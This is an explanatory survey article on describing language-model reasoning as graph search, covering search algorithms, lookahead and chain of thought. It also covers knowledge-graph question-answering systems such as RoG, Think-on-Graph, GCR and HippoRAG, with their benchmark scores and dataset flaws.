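# Multi-step reasoning in language models described as graph search: knowledge graphs and graph algorithms

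## Describing reasoning as movement through a graph

A large language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that writes one small piece at a time. Many of the tasks people give it take several steps, such as proving a statement from premises or answering a question that depends on two separate facts. Researchers often describe such a task as a graph, a set of items with links between them, and solving it as finding a path from one item to another. Some use this description to build systems in which a language model follows the links in an external store of facts. Others give models graph tasks in experiments to find out what procedure a model carries out internally and where that procedure fails. Graphs suit experiments because a computer can generate any number of them, set their difficulty in advance and check every answer exactly.

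### A graph of six nodes

The items in a graph are its nodes and the links are its edges. In a directed graph each edge has a direction, like a one-way street. Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, print a small directed graph with six nodes and five edges:

```
5 → 4 → 1
5 → 3 → 6
2 → 3
```

A path is a sequence of nodes in which an edge leads from each node to the next, so 5, 3, 6 is a path and 5, 4, 6 is not. A node is reachable from another if there is a path to it from that other node. Nodes 1, 3, 4 and 6 are reachable from node 5, but node 2 is not, because its only edge points away from it.

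Suppose the task is to get from node 5 to node 6. Breadth-first search (BFS) explores in rounds. The first round finds every node one step from the start, here 3 and 4. The second finds the nodes one step further, 1 and 6, and the search stops because 6 is the goal. BFS always finds a shortest path, but it has to keep track of all the nodes at the edge of the search at once.

Depth-first search (DFS) follows one branch to its end and then backtracks. If it starts at node 5 and tries node 4 first, it goes on to 1, finds no way out, returns through 4 to 5, and then goes through 3 to 6. The full record of that search is 5, 4, 1, 4, 5, 3, 6. If it tries node 3 first, the record is 5, 3, 6. The definition of DFS in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) also has the search mark each node it visits. Without these marks, if the graph had an edge from 1 back to 5, the search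 could repeat 5, 4, 1 forever.

The same graph can represent a proof. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Kim and He, 2024) gives an example in English whose edges match the numbered ones. If Alice is a mammal (node 5), she has fur (4), and if she has fur, she sheds (1). If she is a mammal, she is also warm-blooded (3), and if she is warm-blooded, she can shiver (6). Birds (2) are warm-blooded too. The task is to prove that Alice can shiver, given that she is a mammal. The right next step is "Alice is warm-blooded". "Alice has fur" is also true, but it doesn't help prove that she can shiver. Proofs match paths in this way only if each rule has a single condition, because a rule of the form "if A and B, then C" does not fit on one edge.

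Distance from start to goal can be a misleading measure of how hard such a problem is. In a chain of a thousand nodes, each node has only one way forward, so the next step is never in doubt. Researchers therefore use a measure called lookahead, which is the number of BFS rounds from the start needed to identify the correct next step. A chain has a lookahead of 1, whatever its length. The six-node graph has a lookahead of 2, because nodes 3 and 4 are both still candidates after one round, and only the second round reaches the goal, through node 3.

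*Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (Huang, Nickell and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a family tree with a lookahead of 3. The task is to prove that Eve is Alice's great-great-grandmother. Alice's father is Bob, Bob's mother is Carol, Carol's father is David and David's mother is Eve. Bob's father is George, and George's mother is Helen. From Bob, the proof can continue with Carol or George. After two rounds, the search has reached David and Helen, and either might still lead to Eve. In the third round, David leads to Eve and Helen's branch ends. If the goal were an ancestor ten generations beyond Eve, the lookahead would still be 3, because Helen's branch would end at the same point.

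Definitions of lookahead vary slightly. Saparov and colleagues, who introduced the measure, used the length of the correct path or of the longest wrong branch, whichever is shorter. Their formula matches the count of rounds on the six-node graph. For the family tree it gives 2, because the wrong branch is two steps long, but the count of rounds is 3, because the search needs a third round to find that nothing follows Helen. A difference of one hardly matters at a lookahead of 100.

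### Three kinds of graph

The literature applies the word "graph" to at least three different things, and results about one do not automatically carry over to another.

In a knowledge graph, the nodes are entities (people, songs, places) and each edge is a labeled fact. A computer stores each fact as a triple of head, relation and tail. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) uses the phrase "the mother of the singer of 'Superstition'", which rests on two triples, (Superstition, singer, Stevie Wonder) and (Stevie Wonder, mother, Lula). Each step along an edge is a hop, so identifying her is a two-hop question. Stevie Wonder, whom the phrase never names, is the bridge entity. The sequence of labels, "singer" and then "mother", is the relation path.

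In a state graph, each node is a complete situation in some task and each edge is an allowed move. For example, in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a pile of discs between three pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With two discs and pegs A, B and C, two letters describe any situation, the first for the small disc's peg and the second for the large one's, so the graph has nine nodes. The shortest path for taking both discs from A to C is AA, BA, BC, CC. A player doesn't need to draw the whole graph, because the rules are enough to work out the neighbours of the current situation. Even small state graphs can be hard to get through. Simon and Newell (1971), in *Human Problem Solving*, counted only 81 nodes for four discs and 243 for five, and reported that most people find the five-disc puzzle very difficult.

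In a computation graph, the nodes are intermediate results and the edges show which results each one needs. Dziri, Lu and colleagues use 7 × 49 as an example in *Faith and Fate* (2023). The inputs are the digits 7, 4 and 9. Long multiplication first gives 7 × 9 = 63, which splits into a final digit 3 and a carry of 6. Next, 7 × 4 = 28, and 28 + 6 = 34. Putting 34 in front of 3 gives 343. The longest chain of dependent results runs from the digit 9 through 63, 6 and 34 to 343. Dziri and colleagues call the length of this chain the reasoning depth, which here is four steps.

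Computing 343 requires every node in the computation graph, whereas getting from 5 to 6 in the six-node graph requires only one good route. The sum 34 can't be computed until both 28 and the carry are known. There are no wrong routes to avoid, but an error at 63 affects every result that depends on it. The two kinds of graph are easy to confuse. Dziri and colleagues introduce computation graphs by remarking that human problem solving resembles a graph of partial solutions with operators as its edges, which describes a state graph. In their formal definition, however, the operations belong to the nodes, and the edges only carry the arguments.

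### One forward pass and a written chain

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token of the prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. In every layer an operation called attention brings information from other positions in the text to each position, and the layer adds the result to the vector already there. In the simplified transformer that Ma and Sojoudi analyse, layer *l* computes

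X⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = X⁽ˡ⁾ + σ(Atten⁽ˡ⁾(X⁽ˡ⁾)),

where X⁽ˡ⁾ holds the vectors that enter the layer, Atten⁽ˡ⁾ is attention with that layer's own weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and σ replaces negative values with zero. Full-scale models add a further computation at each position. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. One such run through the stack is a forward pass, and it yields one token.

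Designers choose the number of layers before training because each layer has its own weights, so a two-step question and a two-hundred-step question go through the same stack. Each layer handles all positions at the same time, so a forward pass does a vast amount of work in parallel but only "limited serial computation" (*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, 2026). If each step needs the result of the previous one, the results have to appear at successive layers, and a long enough chain will need more layers than the model has. A chain can still have more steps than the layers it uses, because one layer can join two stretches of path that earlier layers have assembled.

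A chain of thought, the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer, gets around this limit. The software appends each new token to the text and runs the model again, so the next pass starts from the first layer with the earlier result in its input. Writing a hundred tokens therefore takes a hundred sequential passes. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) gives a mathematical account of what this adds. In *Ceiling of a Task*, Fan and Xiao (2026) trained small transformers to write out the steps of a strictly serial problem in group theory, similar to working out the net effect of a long list of shuffles. The models solved inputs of every length, but their accuracy fell to chance when the chain was deleted. Reasoning models, common since late 2024, owe much of their strength to training, usually by reinforcement learning, that makes them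 write long chains before answering.

Latent reasoning, which Huang and colleagues call implicit reasoning, combines several steps inside the model without writing them out. It is still useful when a model writes out its path. At node 5, the model must produce either 3 or 4 as the next token, and it makes that choice in a single forward pass. If it can look two rounds ahead in that pass, it writes 5, 3, 6. If it cannot, it has to guess, and a bad guess leads to the longer record with its detour through 4 and 1, if the model backtracks at all. Saparov and colleagues cite earlier observations of language models making errors after such a wrong turn instead of recovering.

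### Where the graph is, and whether the path is known

Most experiments in this field can be classified by two distinctions, the first of which is where the graph is stored. An in-context graph appears in the prompt. Ma and Sojoudi, for example, write out every edge as a pair of nodes followed by a marker, then give the target and the starting node. Each problem uses a new graph, so memorizing earlier ones doesn't help. An in-weights graph is one the model memorized during training. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025), all examples come from one fixed, giant graph. The model is trained on all its edges, and the test prompt gives an end point but no edges.

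The Stevie Wonder question exists in both forms. Yang and colleagues note that a model can complete the sentence about the singer's mother when the prompt has just stated both facts. Their own experiments leave the facts out, so the model has to recall both from its weights. If the model fails, it may lack one of the facts, or it may know both and not combine them, and an experimenter has to test each fact separately to find out which. An in-context graph rules out the first possibility. An external knowledge graph in a database also counts as in-context here, since its facts reach the model through the prompt.

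The other distinction is between following a known path and searching for an unknown one, and a model can be good at one and poor at the other. "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition'" specifies the path, so the solver follows the "singer" edge and then the "mother" edge without having to choose. Getting from 5 to 6 requires a search. According to Ma and Sojoudi, searching involves following edges but also choosing among alternatives, remembering what has been explored, and backtracking when a branch fails. Path length measures how much following a problem takes, and lookahead measures how much searching the next step takes.

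| | Following a known path | Searching for an unknown path |
|---|---|---|
| **Graph in the prompt** | The prompt states who sang the song and who the singer's mother is, then asks the two-hop question | The prompt lists five edges and asks for a route from 5 to 6 |
| **Graph in the weights** | The prompt asks the two-hop question and nothing else | The prompt names an end point in a memorized graph and asks for the route to it |

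Some authors would reserve the word "reasoning" for the right-hand column. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) define it as a search through states in which each state comes from the one before by s_t = f_t(s_{t−1}). The solver selects the function f_t based on the previous state and stops at the first state that passes a test for having reached the goal, so both the route and the number of steps depend on what it finds along the way. A fixed recipe such as "find the singer, then find the mother" does not meet this definition, although most of the literature calls it multi-hop reasoning. The wider usage is more practical here, but success at following is weak evidence of an ability to search. *Towards an Understanding of Stepwise Inference in Transformers* (2024), among other works, models stepwise reasoning in general as travel from a start node to a goal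 node.

### Older roots

The idea is much older than language models. Nwadike and colleagues trace it to John Locke, who wrote that when the mind cannot compare two ideas directly, it searches for others to put between them. Its modern form comes from Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who in the 1950s began writing programs to simulate human problem solving. In their theory, a person works in a "problem space" whose nodes are states of knowledge. At each node, the person either applies an operator, which leads to a new node, or returns to an earlier one. Simon and Newell stressed how little of the space people visit. In one of their puzzles, the solver must replace the letters in DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT with digits. Given that D is 5, there are 362,880 possible assignments, but many people finish within ten minutes because they start with the columns that leave the fewest options. Simon and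 Newell conceded that their theory took the problem space as given and explained little about how people arrive at one. Their example was finding the smallest number of matches needed in a knockout tennis tournament with 109 players. One could search through the possible pairings, or notice that every match eliminates one player, so the answer must be 108.

Knowledge graph researchers developed their own methods for using paths before language models took over much of the field. *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (2015) describes the Path Ranking Algorithm, which predicts facts missing from a graph. It computes the probability that a walker who picks an outgoing edge at random at every node will follow a given relation path from one entity to another. In the six-node graph, a walker at 5 takes the path through 3 to 6 with probability ½ × 1 = ½. The algorithm uses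 these probabilities as evidence for a direct link, and learns from known facts how much weight to give each relation path. One path it found useful amounts to a readable rule that a person probably attended a college if the sports team that drafted the person is from that college. In *Random Walk Inference and Learning in A Large Scale Knowledge Base*, Lao, Mitchell and Cohen (2011) applied the method to about 500,000 statements that a program called NELL had extracted from the web with many errors. They showed that weighted combinations of paths could reliably infer new statements.

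## Answering questions by following paths in a knowledge graph

The Path Ranking Algorithm had to learn from known facts which relation paths were useful, and it couldn't interpret questions written in ordinary language. A language model can interpret the question and suggest a suitable relation path, but it can't tell which facts a particular graph contains without access to it, and it may generate false ones. Several systems therefore use a language model to choose the path and the graph to check it, and they differ mainly in when they make the check.

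Researchers usually test these systems on two sets of English questions, WebQSP (WebQuestionsSP) and CWQ (ComplexWebQuestions). Both are built on Freebase, a public knowledge graph that closed in 2016. *Reasoning on Graphs* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives Freebase's size as about 88 million entities and 126 million triples. *TRACE* (2026) lists 1,639 test questions for WebQSP and 3,531 for CWQ, each with a formal query that a computer can run on Freebase. The CWQ questions, some of which need four hops, are harder because they extend WebQSP queries, for example with another hop, a second condition or a superlative.

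Three measures are common. Hits@1 is the share of questions for which the system's top answer is correct. Hit is the share for which a correct answer appears anywhere in the output. F1 compares the system's full list of answers with the reference list and is lower when answers are missing or extra.

### Planning the whole path in advance

In RoG, a method by Luo, Li and colleagues, the model first writes a few relation paths that might lead to the answer, without naming any entities. A search program starts from the entity in the question, follows each relation path through the graph and returns every match. The model then reads the matches and answers.

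One of their questions asks what type of government the country with "Northern District" has. ChatGPT, with a chain-of-thought prompt, replied that it needed to know which country the user had in mind. RoG's model proposed a relation path whose labels amount to "first-level division of" and then "form of government". The search program followed it and found:

```
Northern District → Israel → parliamentary system
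```

The model gave "parliamentary system" as its answer and cited the two facts. In the notation of the paper, the probability of an answer a to a question q, given a graph G, is

P(a | q, G) = Σ_z P(a | q, z, G) · P(z | q),

where z runs over the possible relation paths. P(z | q) is the probability that the model proposes z, and P(a | q, z, G) is the probability that it answers a after reading the matches for z. Suppose the model proposes the path above with probability 0.8 and a useless one with probability 0.2, and answers correctly with probability 0.9 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. The total is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. In practice RoG doesn't compute the sum. It takes the three most probable relation paths and shows the model everything they match.

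An untrained model does not know Freebase's relation names, so it needs examples of good relation paths, and the datasets contain only questions and answers. Luo, Li and colleagues fill the gap with the shortest paths in Freebase between the question's entity and the known answer. Their derivation starts from a lower bound,

log P(a | q, G) ≥ E_{z∼Q}[log P(a | q, z, G)] − D_KL(Q(z) ‖ P(z | q)).

Here Q gives equal probability to every relation path that reaches the answer, and D_KL measures how far the model's proposals are from Q. Since Q is fixed, the only way to shrink that distance is to make the model more likely to write those paths. With Z* for the set of shortest relation paths and Z*_K for a sample of K of them, training maximizes

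log P(a | q, Z*_K, G) + (1/|Z*|) Σ_{z∈Z*} log P(z | q).

The first term trains the model to answer from retrieved paths, and the second trains it to propose paths. But a shortest path can reach the right answer through relations that don't always imply it. To illustrate their method, Luo, Li and colleagues answer "Who is the child of Alice" with the relation path "married to" and then "father of". That path would also return any children her husband had from an earlier marriage.

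The model often has to choose among the matches. For a question about the home stadium of the team that won the 1946 World Series, the search returned both Busch Stadium and Roger Dean Stadium, because "arena" edges connect the St. Louis Cardinals to both. The model chose Busch Stadium, the reference answer. ChatGPT without the graph answered Sportsman's Park, which Luo, Li and colleagues classify as a hallucination, although the Cardinals did play there in 1946.

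Luo, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters on the two training sets. Without the planning step, F1 fell from 70.8 to 49.7 on WebQSP and from 56.2 to 33.8 on CWQ. When they instead dropped the reading step and counted every entity at the end of a retrieved path as an answer, F1 fell to 49.6 on WebQSP and 22.3 on CWQ. Recall on WebQSP rose to 79.9 percent, but precision dropped to 46.9 percent, so the paths usually led to the right answers and to many wrong ones. They also gave the model random paths and concluded that these were worse than none. This was true on WebQSP, where F1 was 35.2, but on CWQ random paths scored 37.6, slightly better than no paths.

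### Choosing one hop at a time

A relation path written in advance may match nothing in the graph. *Think-on-Graph* (Sun, Xu et al., 2023) avoids this by showing the model the available edges before each choice. The method, ToG, needs no training, unlike later agents that learn to explore a graph by reinforcement learning. It keeps a beam, a short list of the N most promising partial paths, and extends each by one hop per round.

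The paper's example question is which party holds the majority in the country where Canberra lies. The software lists every relation attached to Canberra, and the model keeps "capital of", "country" and "territory". These lead to Australia and the Australian Capital Territory. The model rates this information as insufficient, so the search runs another round and finds that Australia's prime minister is Anthony Albanese. The graph has no "majority party" edge for Australia, so the model answers with Albanese's party, which it learned in training. If the search reaches its maximum depth without finding enough information, the model answers using only what it learned in training.

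These judgements all require model calls. With N paths, a round can take N calls to choose relations, N to choose entities and one to decide whether to stop. The answer takes one more call, so D rounds take at most 2ND + D + 1 calls, or 22 with the paper's setting of three paths and three rounds. Methods that need less computation make worse choices. When Sun and colleagues replaced ChatGPT's choices with BM25, a ranking method based on shared words, Hits@1 on a sample of 1,000 WebQSP questions fell from 76.2 to 58.7 percent.

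The model may drop the right branch from the beam if that branch looks unpromising until its second or third hop, which is the difficulty that lookahead measures. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2024) make this objection in *Paths-over-Graph*. They add that when a question names several entities, ToG explores from each one separately, while their own method looks for paths that pass through all of them.

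Real graphs also branch far more than the six-node example. In *Efficient LLM-based Subgraph Retrieval for Multi-Hop Knowledge Base Question Answering*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give the example question "What language did Jewish people speak?" The Freebase node for Jewish people has 5,308 edges, of which 5,149 lead to individual people and only 25 to languages. ToG handles such nodes by choosing among relation types before examining any entities.

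### Allowing only paths that exist

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-constrained Reasoning*, move the check into the writing of each token. Before the model starts, a program runs a breadth-first search from the question's entities, collects every path of up to two hops and writes each one out as text. It stores the texts in a trie, or prefix tree, in which texts with the same beginning share a branch. While the model writes a path w, the software gives probability zero to any token that doesn't continue a stored text:

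P(w | q) = ∏ᵢ P(wᵢ | q, w₁…wᵢ₋₁) · C(wᵢ | w₁…wᵢ₋₁).

The factor C is 1 if some stored path begins with the tokens written so far plus wᵢ, and 0 otherwise. When asked where the American football player JaMarcus Russell is from, a model without the constraint wrote that his place of birth was Tampa, but then gave the correct answer, "Mobile, Alabama". With the constraint, the model could write only "Mobile" after "place of birth".

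The software lifts the constraint once a path is complete, and the model adds a tentative answer. The method, GCR, produces ten such paths at once with a small fine-tuned model, and a larger general model uses them to give the final answer. When Luo, Zhao and colleagues skipped the small model and gave the larger one every two-hop path, F1 on WebQSP fell from 73.2 to 52.9. They also measured speed on WebQSP, where GCR made two model calls per question and took 3.6 seconds, against an average of 11.6 calls and 16 seconds for ToG.

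They then removed the constraint and measured how many correct answers came with a path that exists in the graph. With the constraint, all of them do by design. Without it, only 48.1 percent did on CWQ, though the share of questions answered correctly hardly changed. On that dataset, the constraint improved the stated reasoning far more than the answers. On WebQSP, removing the constraint also made the answers worse.

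A path that exists may still be poor evidence. To find the historian Niall Ferguson's wife, GCR follows a path from Ferguson to his son Thomas, then to Thomas's other parent, Ayaan Hirsi Ali. The answer is right, but the path doesn't prove it because parents aren't always married. The two-hop limit also means that the trie has no complete path for a question that needs three hops from its starting entity. *Decoding on Graphs* (2024) describes a similar constraint that works one triple at a time and widens the set of permitted triples after each step, which avoids listing all paths beforehand.

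### Replacing the search with a random walk

Most information is in documents, which have no ready-made graph. Documents are usually supplied to a model through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds passages similar to the question and adds them to the prompt. This works badly if the answer depends on two passages and neither resembles the whole question. *HippoRAG* (Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2024) first turns the passages into a graph. A language model extracts triples from each passage, and the software adds edges between phrases of similar meaning. The model then picks out the named entities in a question, the software matches them to nodes, and an algorithm called personalized PageRank spreads probability outward from those nodes.

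*Equivalence of Personalized PageRank and Successor Representations* (2025) explains the result as the long-run probability of finding a random walker at each node if the walker regularly restarts from a chosen node. In its standard form the update rule is

p⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = α s + (1 − α) W p⁽ᵗ⁾,

where p⁽ᵗ⁾ lists the probability at each node after t updates and s divides the starting probability equally among the question's nodes. W passes each node's probability to its neighbours in equal shares, and α is the probability of a restart, which HippoRAG sets to 0.5.

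Gutiérrez and colleagues use the example question of which Stanford professor works on the neuroscience of Alzheimer's. A toy graph for this question has four nodes and three two-way edges, which link Alzheimer's to Thomas Südhof, Südhof to Stanford, and Stanford to a professor in another field.

| | Alzheimer's | Südhof | Stanford | Other professor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 |
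| After one update | 0.250 | 0.375 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| After two updates | 0.344 | 0.188 | 0.406 | 0.063 |
| In the long run | 0.311 | 0.244 | 0.356 | 0.089 |

In the first update, Alzheimer's passes its whole 0.5 to Südhof, its only neighbour, and Stanford passes 0.25 to each professor. Südhof therefore receives 0.75 and the other professor 0.25. The rule halves these amounts and returns 0.25 to each starting node. In the second update, Südhof receives 0.25 from Alzheimer's and 0.125 from Stanford, a total of 0.375, which is halved to 0.188. Probability keeps moving between the nodes until it settles at the values in the last row. Südhof ends with almost three times as much as the other professor because he receives probability from both starting nodes.

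HippoRAG then scores each passage by adding up the probabilities of the phrases in it. In the toy graph, a passage that mentions Stanford and Südhof scores 0.60, and one that mentions Stanford and the other professor scores 0.44. The full system also gives more starting weight to entities that occur in few passages.

Gutiérrez and colleagues call this a path-finding question, because many professors are one hop from Stanford and many researchers are one hop from Alzheimer's, and the solver has to find someone in both groups. The random walk does this without calling a model during the search. However, it ignores the labels on the edges, so it treats "born in" and "died in" the same. Gutiérrez and colleagues suggest letting relations guide the walk as a future improvement.

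The tests of HippoRAG used 1,000 questions from each of three datasets and measured what percentage of the needed passages appeared among the top five results. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, HippoRAG retrieved 89.1 percent, against 68.2 for ColBERTv2, a strong text retriever. The gain on MuSiQue was small (51.9 against 49.2), and on HotpotQA, which has less need to combine passages, HippoRAG was slightly behind (77.7 against 79.3). Keeping only the starting nodes and removing the walk lowered the average over the three datasets from 72.9 to 56.2. Spreading a little probability to direct neighbours recovered only three points of that, so the longer connections matter. Most of the remaining errors arose earlier, when the model missed entities or extracted poor triples. *From RAG to Memory* (2025) introduces a successor, HippoRAG 2, which ties the passages more closely into the graph and uses a language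 model during retrieval as well.

### Scores on WebQSP and CWQ since 2023

The scores from 2023 and 2024 are now outdated because they depended on models such as Llama 2, ChatGPT and GPT-4. In *KARPA*, Fang, Ma and colleagues (2024) have the model propose a complete relation path and then look for the most similar one in the graph. *Encoder-Free Knowledge-Graph Reasoning with LLMs via Hyperdimensional Path Retrieval* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2025) presents PathHD, which encodes paths as long vectors, compares them with the question and calls a language model only once. The most recent results come from M-ER, a system by Yuan and colleagues that uses a tree search, and OPI, presented in *Ontology-Guided Evidence Path Inference for Multi-hop Knowledge Graph Question Answering* (2026).

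| System | Year | WebQSP (%) | CWQ (%) | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with chain of thought, no graph | 2023 | 67.3 | 46.0 | Hits@1 |
| RoG | 2023 | 85.7 | 62.6 | Hits@1 |
| ToG with GPT-4 | 2023 | 82.6 | 67.6 or 69.5 | Hits@1 |
| GCR with GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | 92.2 | 75.8 | Hit |
| KARPA with GPT-4 | 2024 | 91.2 | 78.4 | Hits@1, sample of 300 |
| PathHD | 2025 | 86.2 | 71.5 | Hits@1, development set |
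| OPI | 2026 | – | 76.5 | Hits@1 |
| M-ER | 2026 | 78.9 | – | Hits@1 |

ToG has two CWQ scores because Sun and colleagues swap its results with those of a variant that needs less computation from one table to another. The scores in the other rows are also hard to compare. *Ontology-Guided Evidence Path Inference* puts OPI 8.9 points above the best earlier result on CWQ, which implies an earlier best of 67.6, but GCR had reached 75.8 two years earlier by a more lenient measure. Yuan and colleagues present 78.9 percent on WebQSP as a gain of seven points over an older method, but RoG had reached 85.7 in 2023. The names of the measures are also unreliable, since Luo, Zhao and colleagues list RoG's Hits@1 scores under "Hit".

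Top-answer scores on CWQ, probably the fairest comparison, rose from 62.6 percent for RoG in 2023 to 76.5 percent for OPI in 2026. Part of that rise must come from the language model, because OPI's best version uses DeepSeek-V3, which is far stronger than RoG's Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters.

### Missing facts and wrong starting points

A system that follows paths can fail because its graph has no path to a correct answer. *Less but Sufficient* (2026) examines the portions of Freebase extracted for each CWQ question in the RoG paper, which later studies have reused. For 683 of the 3,531 test questions, or 19.3 percent, the supplied graph doesn't reach any correct answer. A system that took its answers only from these graphs could score at most 80.7 percent.

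ToG and GCR handle missing edges differently. ToG can fill a gap from the model's memory, as in the Australian example, but what it adds may be false. GCR's constraint blocks every edge that isn't in the graph, even a true one, so the graph alone can't supply the missing step. Sun and colleagues also ran ToG on Wikidata. With ChatGPT, switching from Freebase to Wikidata lowered Hits@1 from 76.2 to 68.6 percent on WebQSP and from 58.8 to 54.9 percent on CWQ, still well above the scores without a graph. They attribute the drop partly to both datasets having come from Freebase and partly to the difficulty of searching such a large graph.

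Researchers have since begun to create gaps in knowledge graphs on purpose. *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (2026) uses a test in which a program deletes important triples with a probability of 20 or 40 percent. The evaluation checks whether the edges a system adds match the deleted ones and whether the source text supports the added edges. *MissDiag* (2026) compares the same system with and without particular kinds of edges, such as those next to the answer, to find out which losses harm its performance. *Explore-over-Graph* (2026) tries to fill the gaps with a model that represents entities and relations as vectors and estimates how likely a missing triple is to be true.

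Starting from the wrong node can be worse than missing an edge, because every path from there can be valid but irrelevant. GCR's constraint would then guarantee a path that exists in the graph but is about the wrong person. Published scores on WebQSP and CWQ measure little of this risk. Luo, Li and colleagues assume that the entities in the question are already linked to the right nodes, and Tan and colleagues say they follow earlier work in assuming the same. The nearest evidence comes from *CypherBench* (2024), which tests how well models translate questions into formal graph queries. The paper examines 50 failures each by GPT-4o and a small Llama model, and finds wrong entity names among the frequent errors of both. In one case, GPT-4o searched for "Natara River" in a graph that listed the river as "Natara".

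### Remembered answers and faulty labels

GPT-4 answered two thirds of the WebQSP questions correctly without a graph, so a correct answer from a graph system doesn't prove that the graph was needed. Fang and colleagues replaced specific details in WebQSP with placeholders so that models couldn't rely on memorized facts about them. Hits@1 fell 13.5 points to 64.3 percent for RoG, 9.4 points to 64.2 percent for ToG, and 4.1 points to 82.3 percent for their own system, KARPA. Names also help a model guess which relations are relevant, so these drops may overstate the role of memory. All three systems still answered most questions correctly, and the graph must have supplied much of the information for those answers.

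The questions and reference answers also have problems. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, checked samples from both datasets by hand and judged only 52 percent of 100 WebQSP examples and 49.3 percent of 300 CWQ examples correct. WebQSP gives "2005" as the answer to where Andy Murray started playing tennis. It names Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016, as the current president of Peru. Another question asks what George Wilson does for a living, without specifying which George Wilson. Exact matching adds errors, such as rejecting "Australian dollar" because the reference answer is "AUD".

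If roughly half the WebQSP labels are sound, a system that matches 92 percent of all the labels must match many that the auditors rejected. The sample of 100 leaves a margin of about ten points either way, which is unlikely to change this conclusion. Some of the rejected labels are incomplete lists, which a correct answer can still match. Others are outdated facts in Freebase. A system that reads Freebase will reproduce them, while a newer model that names Peru's actual president is marked wrong. High scores on these datasets therefore measure agreement with an old database as well as reasoning.

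Zhang and colleagues built a replacement, KGQAGen-10k, from a recent copy of Wikidata. A language model wrote the questions, and a program kept only those whose formal query returned the stated answer. In a manual check, 96.3 percent of 300 examples were correct. GPT-4o alone got 54.2 percent of the questions right, counting differently worded answers as correct if another model judged that they meant the same. ToG, GCR and Plan-on-Graph raised this to between 59 and 60 percent. GPT-4o reached 84.9 percent when given the exact facts from which each question was written, so on this clean data the three path-following systems captured only about a fifth of the gain that perfect retrieval would bring. With the same facts, the small Llama 2 model rose from 12.3 to 73.8 percent.

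### When a graph retrieves better than plain text search

Searching documents directly takes fewer resources than building a graph from them. *When to use Graphs in RAG* (2025) finds that plain text retrieval also does better on simple questions, recovering 83.2 percent of the evidence for such questions on a collection of novels. Graph methods did better as questions became more complex and the evidence lay in distant parts of the text. In *RAG vs. GraphRAG*, Han (2025) tested both approaches with the same data preparation and settings and also found that each has its own strengths.

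Noise seems to be the main drawback of using a graph. *LinearRAG* (2025) found that graph methods, including HippoRAG, retrieved somewhat more of the needed evidence than plain retrieval but also much more irrelevant text. The relevance of what they retrieved was between 36.9 and 54.6 percent, compared with 62.9 percent for plain retrieval. In the paper's example, a question about the effects of climate change brings in passages on economic policy because a weak chain of edges connects the two topics.

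## Training agents to explore a graph step by step

Think-on-Graph chooses one hop at a time, but its model doesn't learn from choices that turn out badly. Reinforcement learning can improve those choices by training an agent, a program that acts repeatedly and sees the result of each action. The agent explores the graph many times, and training makes the actions that led to a reward more likely.

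### The walk as a series of decisions

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *M-Walk*, use the example of a graph that lacks the fact of Barack Obama's citizenship. The agent starts at Obama with the query "citizenship" and should finish at the USA. At step t, its state contains the query and everything it has seen and done so far:

s_t = s_{t−1} ∪ {a_{t−1}, n_t, E(n_t), N(n_t)}.

Here a_{t−1} is the previous action, n_t is the current node, and E(n_t) and N(n_t) are that node's edges and neighbours. The agent can follow any edge in E(n_t) or choose STOP, which ends the walk and submits the current node as the answer. The reward is 1 if that node is correct and 0 otherwise, and intermediate steps earn no reward. The state has to include the history because the current node alone doesn't determine the right move. At Hawaii, for example, the agent can identify the USA as the right next node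 only if its state includes the goal of finding a citizenship.

Early in training, rewards are rare because an untrained agent seldom stops at the right node. MINERVA, which Das and colleagues presented in 2018, sampled walks and reinforced the successful ones. M-Walk added Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many walks and steers later ones towards branches that have scored well or that it has rarely tried. On a puzzle about measuring liquid with three containers, M-Walk succeeded 99 percent of the time, against 49 percent for basic reinforcement learning. It was only slightly better than MINERVA at predicting missing facts in the NELL knowledge graph (89.9 against 87.6 in mean average precision). On another knowledge graph, M-Walk ranked the right node first for 41 percent of all queries and for about 80 percent of the queries where its search reached that node. Most of its errors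 therefore came from failing to reach the node.

### Search-on-Graph-R1

In newer agents, a language model makes the decisions. In *Search-on-Graph-R1*, Sun, Hao and colleagues (2026) train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to explore all of Freebase. The agent either calls a tool named Search or ends the walk by writing its final answer. The state is the text so far, which contains the question, its entities, and all earlier calls and their results.

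The search tool takes a list of entities and a direction, and returns a table of the triples that lead into or out of them. If the table would exceed 50 rows, the tool returns a summary of the available relations, and the agent has to call it again, specifying which relations to retrieve. An earlier version accepted only one entity per call, and models often looked up only some of the entities they needed and missed the answers connected to the others.

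One CWQ question asks for the capital of the state whose major export is apple trees. The path is

```
Apple Tree → (unnamed node) → Washington → Olympia
```

where the unnamed node is one that Freebase uses to group the details of a fact.

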